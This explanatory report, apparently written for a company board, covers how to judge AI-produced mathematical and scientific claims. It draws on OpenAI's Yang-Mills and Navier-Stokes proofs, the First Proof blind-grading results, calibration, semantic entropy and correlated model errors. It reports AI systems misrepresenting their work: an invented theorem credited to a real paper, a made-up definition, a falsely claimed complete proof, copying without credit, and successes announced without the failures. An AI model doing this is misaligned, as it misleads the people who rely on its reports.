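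The Nobel laureate David Gross led the committee that examined the result. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), a Russian account of the case in Троицкий вариант — Наука, lists the other members as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe was a founder of the Clay Institute and wrote the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Woit objects that only Jaffe is an expert in constructing such theories rigorously. But the committee's main task was to compare the code with the physics, and Douglas had already formalised a simpler quantum field theory in Lean.

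Mint reports that Lean had checked the reasoning, so the physicists only had to check that the code stated the right problem, which still took expertise. One commenter on Woit's post points out that someone could prove that a quantum field theory exists, then find that it was only a complicated version of a theory in which particles never interact. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks that would rule this out. The committee wrote its own, stronger tests to prevent this kind of problem.

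Physicists and mathematicians still disagree about what the result amounts to. They construct this kind of theory as the limit of a series of approximations. A *compactness* argument shows that at least some of the approximations approach a limit, but not that they all approach the same one, and it may reveal little about the limit's properties. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes the official problem description, which excludes existence proofs of this kind unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. He argues that OpenAI has not established enough of them. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper acknowledges that it does not prove the limit is unique. Lean cannot settle the dispute over which properties are enough.

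The committee initially withheld the written proof but released it after criticism. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit writes that the same release covers two further theories, and that the committee's assessments of them are highly incomplete. OpenAI had described one of them as a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. Woit replies that it cannot be one because it contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. He is a hostile critic who calls the whole announcement a publicity stunt, but another physicist can check this objection against the text. The committee's verdict on the pure Yang–Mills theorem does not extend to the broader claim, even though OpenAI announced both together. Directors who read only a one-page summary of an AI answer could easily miss this difference.

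The physicist Vishnu Jejjala, quoted by Head Topics, attributes the success to a fixed target, an existing strategy and an answer that a computer could verify line by line. A company can at least fix its target by having its chemists write down the yield and lifetime they need before anyone tests the catalyst. Nobody can then redefine success to suit the results.

### When the formal proof and the paper differ

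Even if the formal theorem is the right one, the text that people read may contain a different argument, as it does in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together found the solution in roughly 88 hours. The solution shows that, under the equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The paper is 166 pages long (Science News, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

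Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code. They begin with a school-level example of what can go wrong. The task is to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

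The team found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma, or intermediate result, limits how large the output of an operation can be, given the derivatives (rates of change) of its input. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of the output takes m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the code uses a different method to bound the effect of pressure and gets a different bound, which is hard to compare with the paper's. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it identified the discrepancy in under four minutes, but confirming such differences by hand was slow and delicate.

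Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how an AI system translates a proof. The system uses the written argument as a guide and revises the code until Lean accepts it, but nothing in that procedure rewards staying close to the original. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument. They also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguity can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. But people can still compare a particular passage with its code, as this team did.

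They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, both may be correct. But Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians who want to rely on the intermediate results in the paper must review those separately. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies were doing only part of the job.

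Companies can run into the same problem outside mathematics. An AI system might produce a demand forecast in a spreadsheet and a memo explaining it. Even if an analyst confirms that the spreadsheet calculates correctly, the memo may describe assumptions that the spreadsheet doesn't use. Somebody has to compare the two before the board relies on the memo.

The theorem also has to apply to what people want to use it for. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft. The proof shows that the equations can break down under a specially constructed force, but this is no reason to think they fail for an ordinary wing.

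### Whether the answer is new

Mathematicians also argued about where the Navier–Stokes proof had come from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method.

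OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort and recognises the pair's priority on the related problem. It denies having seen any of their work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Howlett writes that the two methods are similar, but that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach. The similarity could therefore come from a common source, and does not show that OpenAI copied anything.

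The dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The same concern applies if the chemicals company's chemists type confidential results into an outside system. Before they do, the company's lawyers should find out whether the supplier may keep the data or train models on it.

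None of this affects whether the theorem is true. Novelty is a separate question, and the AI system's claim that its answer is new is weak evidence, because a language model has no index of the texts it learned from.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. TechCrunch reported that the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, explained that he listed a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which was useful but was not the discovery Weil had announced.

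An answer that only resembles earlier work is harder to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI and Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem, and some mathematicians questioned whether the approach was new, according to TechSpot. One way to avoid this difficulty is to ask questions whose answers nobody has published, as the First Proof project does in testing AI systems on research mathematics.

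A new result may also come partly from the person who asked. On September 23rd 2026 Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If those findings were unpublished, no literature search could have revealed them. The company should record what its chemists told the system, because some of the recipe may be their own idea.

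Such records also matter for patents. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. A company that wants to patent the catalyst in the United States must therefore show what its chemists contributed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper would be an awkward model for such records because, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out, it names OpenAI as the author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

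A patent also requires that the invention was not already public. The company's patent attorney should search for the composition in journals, theses and old patents, including foreign ones. This search can show that the catalyst is known but cannot prove it is new, because a rival may later find a document the attorney missed. The company can also spoil its own application by publishing the recipe or discussing it with outsiders who have no duty of confidentiality.

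Most countries give the patent to the first applicant, so a rival that has quietly developed the same catalyst could file first while the board deliberates. The company may have to file before it knows whether the catalyst works. Filing costs very little compared with converting a plant, but the application must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and an unsupported prediction may not satisfy the patent office.

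Novelty also affects the answer's value. If an old thesis describes the catalyst and no patent covers it, the company can use it freely, but so can its competitors. Prices may then fall as they convert their plants. If someone else holds a valid patent, the company needs a licence, and the owner can demand part of the gain. Before the board uses the 80-million-dollar figure, it should ask which of these situations the finance department assumed.

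## Estimating how often the source is right

Even after management has checked the references, the arithmetic and the patents, the board does not know whether the catalyst works. It can make a first estimate without a new experiment by using the *base rate*, the share of comparable earlier answers from the same AI system that proved right. The base rate is a good starting point because it does not depend on how persuasive the new proposal is.

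### Counting earlier answers

The chemicals company has already made and tested 50 catalysts that the same system proposed. Ten of them worked, so the base rate is 20%.

Fifty is a small sample, and luck could have moved the figure in either direction. Statisticians express this with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

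[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. With p = 0.2 and n = 50, the range runs from about 11% to 33%. If the company had four times as many results at the same success rate, 40 out of 200, the range would be about half as wide, from 15% to 26%.

Counting the successes takes more care than applying the formula. Managers should first give "worked" the same meaning it has in the 80-million-dollar forecast. If ten catalysts performed well in a flask but nobody ran them in a plant, 20% is the success rate in flasks, and the rate in plants is probably lower.

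Boards should count only answers that somebody has confirmed or refuted. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical preprints within a day, but mathematicians had hardly begun to read them, so 0.4% is not their error rate. Unchecked answers may also differ from checked ones. A bad catalyst can fail in an afternoon, while a good one needs months of durability tests, so an early count will contain too many failures. If the chemists tested only the proposals they liked, the count may instead contain too many successes. Suppose 10 of 50 tested proposals worked and another 30 were never tested. The true success rate could be anywhere from 12.5% (10 of 80), if all 30 would have failed, to 50% (40 of 80), if all 30 would have worked.

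Failures are easy to lose track of because people rarely write memos about recipes that didn't work. The company should therefore open a record when an answer arrives, before anyone knows the outcome. The record should include the question, the version of the system, the exact claim, any stated confidence, and the test that will show whether the claim is correct.

### Choosing the comparison group

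Someone has to decide which earlier answers are comparable, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Suppose that 40 of the 50 proposals were small variations on known catalysts, of which nine worked, and the other ten were unfamiliar compositions, of which one worked. The base rate is 22.5% for the variations and 10% for the unfamiliar compositions. If the new catalyst is unfamiliar, the 10% figure is more relevant, but it rests on only ten cases, and its interval runs from about 2% to 40%. The board could reasonably start from the overall rate of 20% and go somewhat lower.

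The choice of test problems can matter more than the width of any interval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten unpublished research problems, according to First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems. The 95% interval for that result is roughly 40% to 89%. But in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave a pre-release version of the same model 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, and it resolved two, or 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 10%.

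Both counts are correct. First Proof's contributors had already solved their problems, with proofs of at most 12 pages. Bloom picked what he considered the most difficult and interesting of the 652 Erdős problems still open. The Erdős test also required a formal proof in Lean and allowed only 300 dollars of computing per problem, so the model may have found arguments that it could not formalise before the budget ran out. A board that asked how good Astra is at mathematics could have heard 70% or 3%, and a confidence interval around either figure would not have revealed the difference.

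An answer that surprises the company's own specialists is probably more like an open problem than a solved one. A manager who wants to convert the plant will prefer the group that makes the source look more accurate. The company can reduce this bias by asking someone outside the project to choose the group before counting, and showing the board the rates for the two or three most plausible groups.

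### The first batch of First Proof

First Proof began in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians with no ties to AI companies ran the first batch and drew its ten problems from their own unpublished research, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Each problem had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared online, so a model could not have memorised it. In the organisers' trial, two leading models confidently offered proofs of all ten. Only two proofs were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

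The organisers then gave everyone else a week. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, based on feedback from experts, that at least six of the resulting proofs had a high chance of being correct. By February 20th, the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had persuaded the company that one of the six, its proof of Problem 2, was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI employs strong mathematicians and had consulted others, but it still misjudged the proof for several days.

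OpenAI's submissions also could not show how often the model succeeds unaided, because staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy and, for some problems, selected the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The same doubt applied to other entrants. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers could not always tell how much people had helped, and that they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

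### Blind grading in the second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out the procedure:

- Contributors supplied problems from their own research with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
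- Each contributor wrote down in advance how novel the proof was, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. Another expert checked the human proof.
- The organisers tried the candidate problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes. They dropped one problem because a model reduced it at once to a known result, and another because a model found a paper that made it easy. The models solved none of the final ten.
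- Each system got one attempt, 24 hours and no human help.
- Editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution.

The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. They considered an error minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly written.

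ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was entered on its own, without a harness. The other three systems were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more models many times and have them check each other's work. The editors' decisions were as follows.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
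| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two grades count as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The pass rate rises to 16 of 29 (55%) without Momus, whose developers reported technical faults that had corrupted parts of its run.

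ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's side, so it scored six out of ten, or six out of nine if that problem is excluded. Abouzaid and colleagues think it might well have solved that problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts its score at "six or seven", and a later First Proof press release implies seven. A company that measures its own AI system will meet similar cases and should decide beforehand how to count crashes and borderline answers.

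### What the wrong proofs looked like

On Problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was practically the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. Momus made up a definition on Problem 10 and tried to prove something false on two other problems. Moonshot proved a weaker theorem than the organisers had asked for, which a hurried reader might have accepted.

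The most worrying case for a board is ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5. It claimed a complete proof and correctly identified the crucial step, but supported that step with a published result that holds almost everywhere, as though it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

In other failed solutions, ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved the main result of Problem 4, and Moonshot and Momus identified what was missing on Problem 5. A director can give such an admission much more weight than a claim that a solution is complete.

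Referees also noticed that many solutions explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Readers need the most detail on the hardest steps, so a solution's length is a poor guide to its quality. Several correct solutions to Problem 2 also followed a published paper very closely without properly acknowledging it, and one copied parts almost line by line.

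The organisers conclude that AI systems can sometimes find new arguments, as they did on three problems, but do best when a problem resembles published work. Castelvecchi reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thinks the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Harnesses did better than the models inside them but cost far more, and ProofCouncil's failed attempt at Problem 4 cost 951 dollars.

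Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions are to check. Thirty specialists took two days to grade 39 of them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave money to the project without conditions, and the organisers used some of it to pay the referees but none to pay themselves.

### Stronger systems four months later

The June figures soon went out of date. In October 2026, First Proof tested newer systems on ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved for $117. A new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on Astra, solved nine. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Humanize, a harness built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none.

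The new problems may have been easier or harder than the old ones, so the scores do not measure progress exactly. Ten problems are also too few to rank systems closely. The 95% interval for nine out of ten is about 60% to 98%, which overlaps heavily with Astra's. The improvement still matters for the chemicals company, because if its 50 results came from an older version of the AI system, the 20% may be too low. It may also be too high, because a new version can be worse at a particular task even if it is better on average.

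First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists an entry from Anthropic called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5. In this batch, a wrong answer could score below zero, while no answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Whether that is better than seven correct answers out of ten depends on the damage a wrong answer does, which may be a lost afternoon for a mathematician but is a 40 million dollar loss for the chemicals company.

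### Known-answer tests inside a company

A company can build up a record without waiting years by giving the AI system *known-answer tests*, which are questions whose answers the company knows and the AI cannot have seen. There are three good sources of such questions.

The first is unpublished results. The chemicals company's laboratory notebooks describe materials that nobody outside the company has heard of, including many that failed. Failures are especially valuable because journals publish few of them. The chemists could give the system each material's composition and recipe and ask whether it worked. They should report the system's accuracy on good and bad materials separately, because if 80% of the materials failed, a system that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time.

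A company can also test the system by withholding data. It might give the system its sales figures up to the end of 2024, ask for a forecast of 2025 and compare the forecast with actual sales. This works only if the model's training ended before 2025 and the model cannot look up the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom cut their systems off from the internet and supplied an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers instead. A company could do the same with its own documents.

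Finally, some questions should have no answer. No catalyst can push a reaction beyond its equilibrium, the point at which the forward and backward reactions balance, so the chemists could ask for one that produces more than the equilibrium yield at a fixed temperature and pressure. They could also ask for the measured lifetime of a material that nobody has tested. The system should decline to answer or point out the mistake. Because the usual training tests reward guessing, it may well answer anyway, and the company should know how often it does.

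First Proof's precautions apply here with little change. The supplier must agree not to keep the questions. Someone should set the marking rules before seeing any answers, and the chemist who marks them shouldn't know which system produced each answer. The test must use the same model, software and settings as the real work, since the software around a model can change the results considerably. The company should retire each question after use, in case it ends up in a later model's training data.

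Markers need to check that an answer fits what the question meant. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI models to prove or refute conjectures from recent papers. Some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the papers' authors had probably meant to exclude. One was a network with a single point and no connections, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Similarly, a system might propose a catalyst that reaches the target yield but costs more than the product sells for.

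These tests measure how well the system judges materials that chemists describe, whereas the catalyst is a new material that the system proposed. A system may be much better at one task than the other, so the test results should supplement the record of the 50 proposals but cannot replace it.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

An AI system will usually give a probability when asked. Known-answer tests can measure whether the system is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose it gives 40 test answers with 80% confidence and 24 are correct. The observed rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 74%, so the company should no longer treat this system's 80% confidence as an 80% chance of being correct.

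Published measurements give little reason to trust a model's stated confidence unchecked. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that researchers released in January 2025, asks models to state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time, answered about 3% correctly, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was around 90 percentage points. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the researchers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a company can find out only by testing them on its own questions.

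The 2026 evidence from First Proof is coarser. OpenAI gave six proofs a high chance of being correct and soon withdrew one. That is consistent with good calibration if "high" meant about 80%, but nobody had attached a number. Two contributors to the second batch estimated a 40% to 50% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would give a clear and correct verification for their problem, and none of the four systems did. One problem is not enough to show that they were overconfident. A company would need dozens of numerical forecasts to judge that.

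Boards can also gauge confidence by having the same question asked repeatedly. In additional runs on the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra refuted one conjecture in all six attempts but proved two others in only one of three attempts. Lean checked every proof, so repetition measured how reliably the model could find an answer. The catalyst has no such check, and a system that returns the same recipe six times may be repeating the same mistake.

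The board should also ask whether the proposals with higher stated confidence succeeded more often, because good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 20% of a system's proposals work and it gives every proposal 20% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the company choose between them.

### Different rates for different statements

An overall accuracy figure for a long answer can hide large differences between the kinds of statement it contains. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that analyses data, reads scientific papers and writes research reports. Scientists who evaluated these reports repeated the data analyses in their own code and compared other claims with the literature. They marked each statement as supported, refuted or unsure.

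Outside scientists judged 79.4% of the Kosmos statements they evaluated to be accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined and interpreted results. Edison Scientific, which sells access to Kosmos, organised the evaluation, so these are still a supplier's figures about its own product.

Boards mostly act on interpretations, which were the least accurate kind of statement. The chemicals company should record separately how often the system's cited measurements, predicted yields and predicted lifetimes proved right. The 20% applies only to whether the catalyst works.

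### Successes without the attempts

Suppliers often support their claims with a list of discoveries. The mathematician Terence Tao said of such evidence in a July 2026 lecture, later published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom, who quote him, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Ten announced successes could come from 12 attempts or from 10,000, so a board cannot use the list alone to estimate how often the system is right.

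In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems "without success". Brown did not say how many, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out a success rate, even if all ten results are correct.

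The Erdős test shows how much the missing attempts can matter. Besides the main test, Adamczewski and Bloom ran many less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra eventually resolved five of the 68 conjectures. All the attempts together cost more than 220,000 dollars, while the cheapest successful run for each of the five conjectures cost about 1,600 dollars in total. Both totals are accurate, but a company that budgeted from the smaller one would underestimate the full cost by a factor of more than 100.

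One remedy is to choose the questions at random before anyone knows the results. Jenne and colleagues collected recent conjectures and drew 200, each from a different paper. OpenAI's models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering about 62% of the sample. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each one, and 84% passed, or roughly 105 of the 200. The sample was properly chosen, but no expert has checked these answers, so the study cannot yet show how often the models are right.

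The same trap can occur inside an AI system that generates many candidates and presents only those that pass a screen. Suppose it considers 1,000 materials, ten of which would work. If the screen passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, the system will present nine materials that work and about 50 that don't.

| | Would work | Would not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
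| Pass the screen | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |

Of the 58 or so materials that pass, nine would work, or about 15%. That is much higher than the 1% of original candidates that would have worked, but most of the materials that pass still wouldn't work, because bad candidates so outnumbered good ones. A manager who hears that the screen catches 95% of bad materials could easily but wrongly conclude that a material which passes has a 95% chance of working.

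Selection also inflates the promised benefits. If the system predicts the yield of 1,000 materials and proposes the one with the highest predicted yield, it will tend to pick a material whose yield it has overestimated. The finance department should compare predicted and measured yields for earlier proposals before it relies on the 80-million-dollar gain.

The board should therefore ask the supplier how many candidates the system considered and how it chose this one. If the system chose the earlier 50 in the same way, their 20% success rate already includes the effect of the screen, so the new catalyst's passing it is no reason to raise the estimate. If the system drew the earlier proposals from a few dozen candidates and this one from a million, the earlier proposals are hardly comparable to this one. The company would then need to measure the new procedure's success rate separately.

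## Testing the answer from outside

The 20% base rate describes the AI system's proposals in general. To learn more about this particular catalyst, the company can test the proposal in ways that don't require anyone to follow the reasoning behind it. A pilot is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive, so cheaper tests should come first.

### How much a test result is worth

A test is informative if right answers pass it more often than wrong ones. The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is the share of right answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. To update an estimate, the company expresses it as odds and multiplies:

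odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The company asks the AI system to predict the yields in plant records the system has never seen, using the same method that produced the new catalyst, and checks how close the predictions come. Suppose 80% of proposals that work pass this test, and 20% of those that don't work also pass. The catalyst starts with a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The odds become 4 to 4, so the chance that the catalyst works rises to 50%.

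Counting gives the same result. Of 100 proposals, 20 would work and 80 would not. The test passes 16 from each group, so half of those that pass would work. If the catalyst had failed the test, the likelihood ratio would have been 20% divided by 80%, or a quarter. The odds would have fallen to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%.

The pass rates are estimates. If the company took them from its 50 earlier proposals, they are based on 8 passes among the 10 that worked and 8 among the 40 that failed. The 95% intervals run from 49% to 94% for the first rate and from about 10% to 35% for the second. A board should therefore treat the 50% chance after a pass as the middle of a wide range, from 26% at the least favourable ends of both intervals to 69% at the most favourable ends.

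### Asking the same system again

The easiest test is to reword the question and ask it again in a fresh session, where the system has no access to its earlier answer. A leading model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so asking twice could have shown that it was guessing.

In 2023, researchers at Oxford turned this idea into a measurement called *semantic entropy*, and in 2024 they published an improved version in *Nature*. A model can express one answer in many ways, so the method compares meanings instead of words. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the group that developed it, gives the steps:

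1. Ask the question several times. About five answers are enough.
2. Work out how probable the model considered each answer, from the probabilities of its pieces of text, with an adjustment for length.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model can do this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group, and scale them so that the groups sum to 1.
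5. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

If the supplier does not disclose the probabilities, the company can use the share of answers in each group instead. Suppose the company asks the system for a catalyst ten times. If all ten answers name the same composition, the entropy is zero. If seven name one composition, two name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.80. Ten different compositions would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. High entropy suggests the system is making something up.

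Grouping requires some judgement. In one case OATML describes, the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the question depended on the difference. The chemists should decide beforehand how similar two recipes must be to count as one.

OATML estimates that the test takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. That is trivial for a short question, but could cost thousands of dollars for a system that works on each answer for hours.

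The method catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers, warned that it would not catch consistent mistakes (University of Oxford, 2024). Asking again changes the random choices the model makes as it writes, but not the numbers it learned in training. Liu and colleagues point out that an error consistently built in during training will appear in every sample. Even if the model gives a false answer a probability of 97%, there is a 74% chance that ten fresh sessions will all return it.

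Models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 15 more times and separated the errors that stayed the same from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting the varying errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant errors, which was often worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many constant ones.

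Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY found something similar with newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that, for many questions the models got wrong, all the answers to a question had the same meaning, which makes the entropy zero. The share of such questions ranged from 39% on one set to 99% on a set of financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Measures that also used the model's word-by-word probabilities often did better, but none was best everywhere.

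Asking a model the same question again may be a weaker test when the model reasons step by step. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, so asking again was less likely to expose an error. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, so users were still better off with it.

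The best figures on how well consistency indicates a right answer come from finance. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded and rearranged versions of finance questions. Their counts imply that 92.5% of right answers stayed consistent, but so did 60.2% of wrong ones. Right answers were therefore about 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to stay consistent. If the same rates held for catalysts, which nobody has shown, consistency would raise an answer's chance of being right from 20% to about 28%, and inconsistency would lower it to below 5%. Repeating a question takes little effort and is worth doing mainly because it can reveal a bad answer.

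### Asking a different model

A second model has different learned numbers, so it might not repeat the errors that the first makes every time. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Of the questions on which one model always made the same error, a second model also made that error consistently on only 9.6%.

Most other studies are less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both chose a wrong answer, they chose the same one 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different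 companies had built them.

In specialised fields, models' errors can overlap even more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven medical AI systems on difficult patient cases, concludes that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion." On nine of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven picked the same operation for a patient who did not need one.

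Statisticians can convert this overlap into a number of *effective votes*, which is the number of fully independent voters that would carry about as much information as the panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models. The error correlation ρ is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to models that checked product labels, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two replies.

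| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and instructions | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adding models soon stops helping. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of models would count for only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent models of the same accuracy.

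These correlations depend partly on how researchers score the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories and found an average correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.21 under a different scoring method.

Agreement can also be strong evidence if the models rarely err on that kind of question. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to only six of 198 hard science problems and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were marking errors. But 80% of the chemicals company's earlier proposals failed, so there are many more false answers for models to agree on.

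A company that wants a second opinion should look for a model that makes different mistakes, and choosing one from another developer does not guarantee that. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from the same company. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were also much less accurate, and a panel that included them did no better than a vote among the three leading models in the table.

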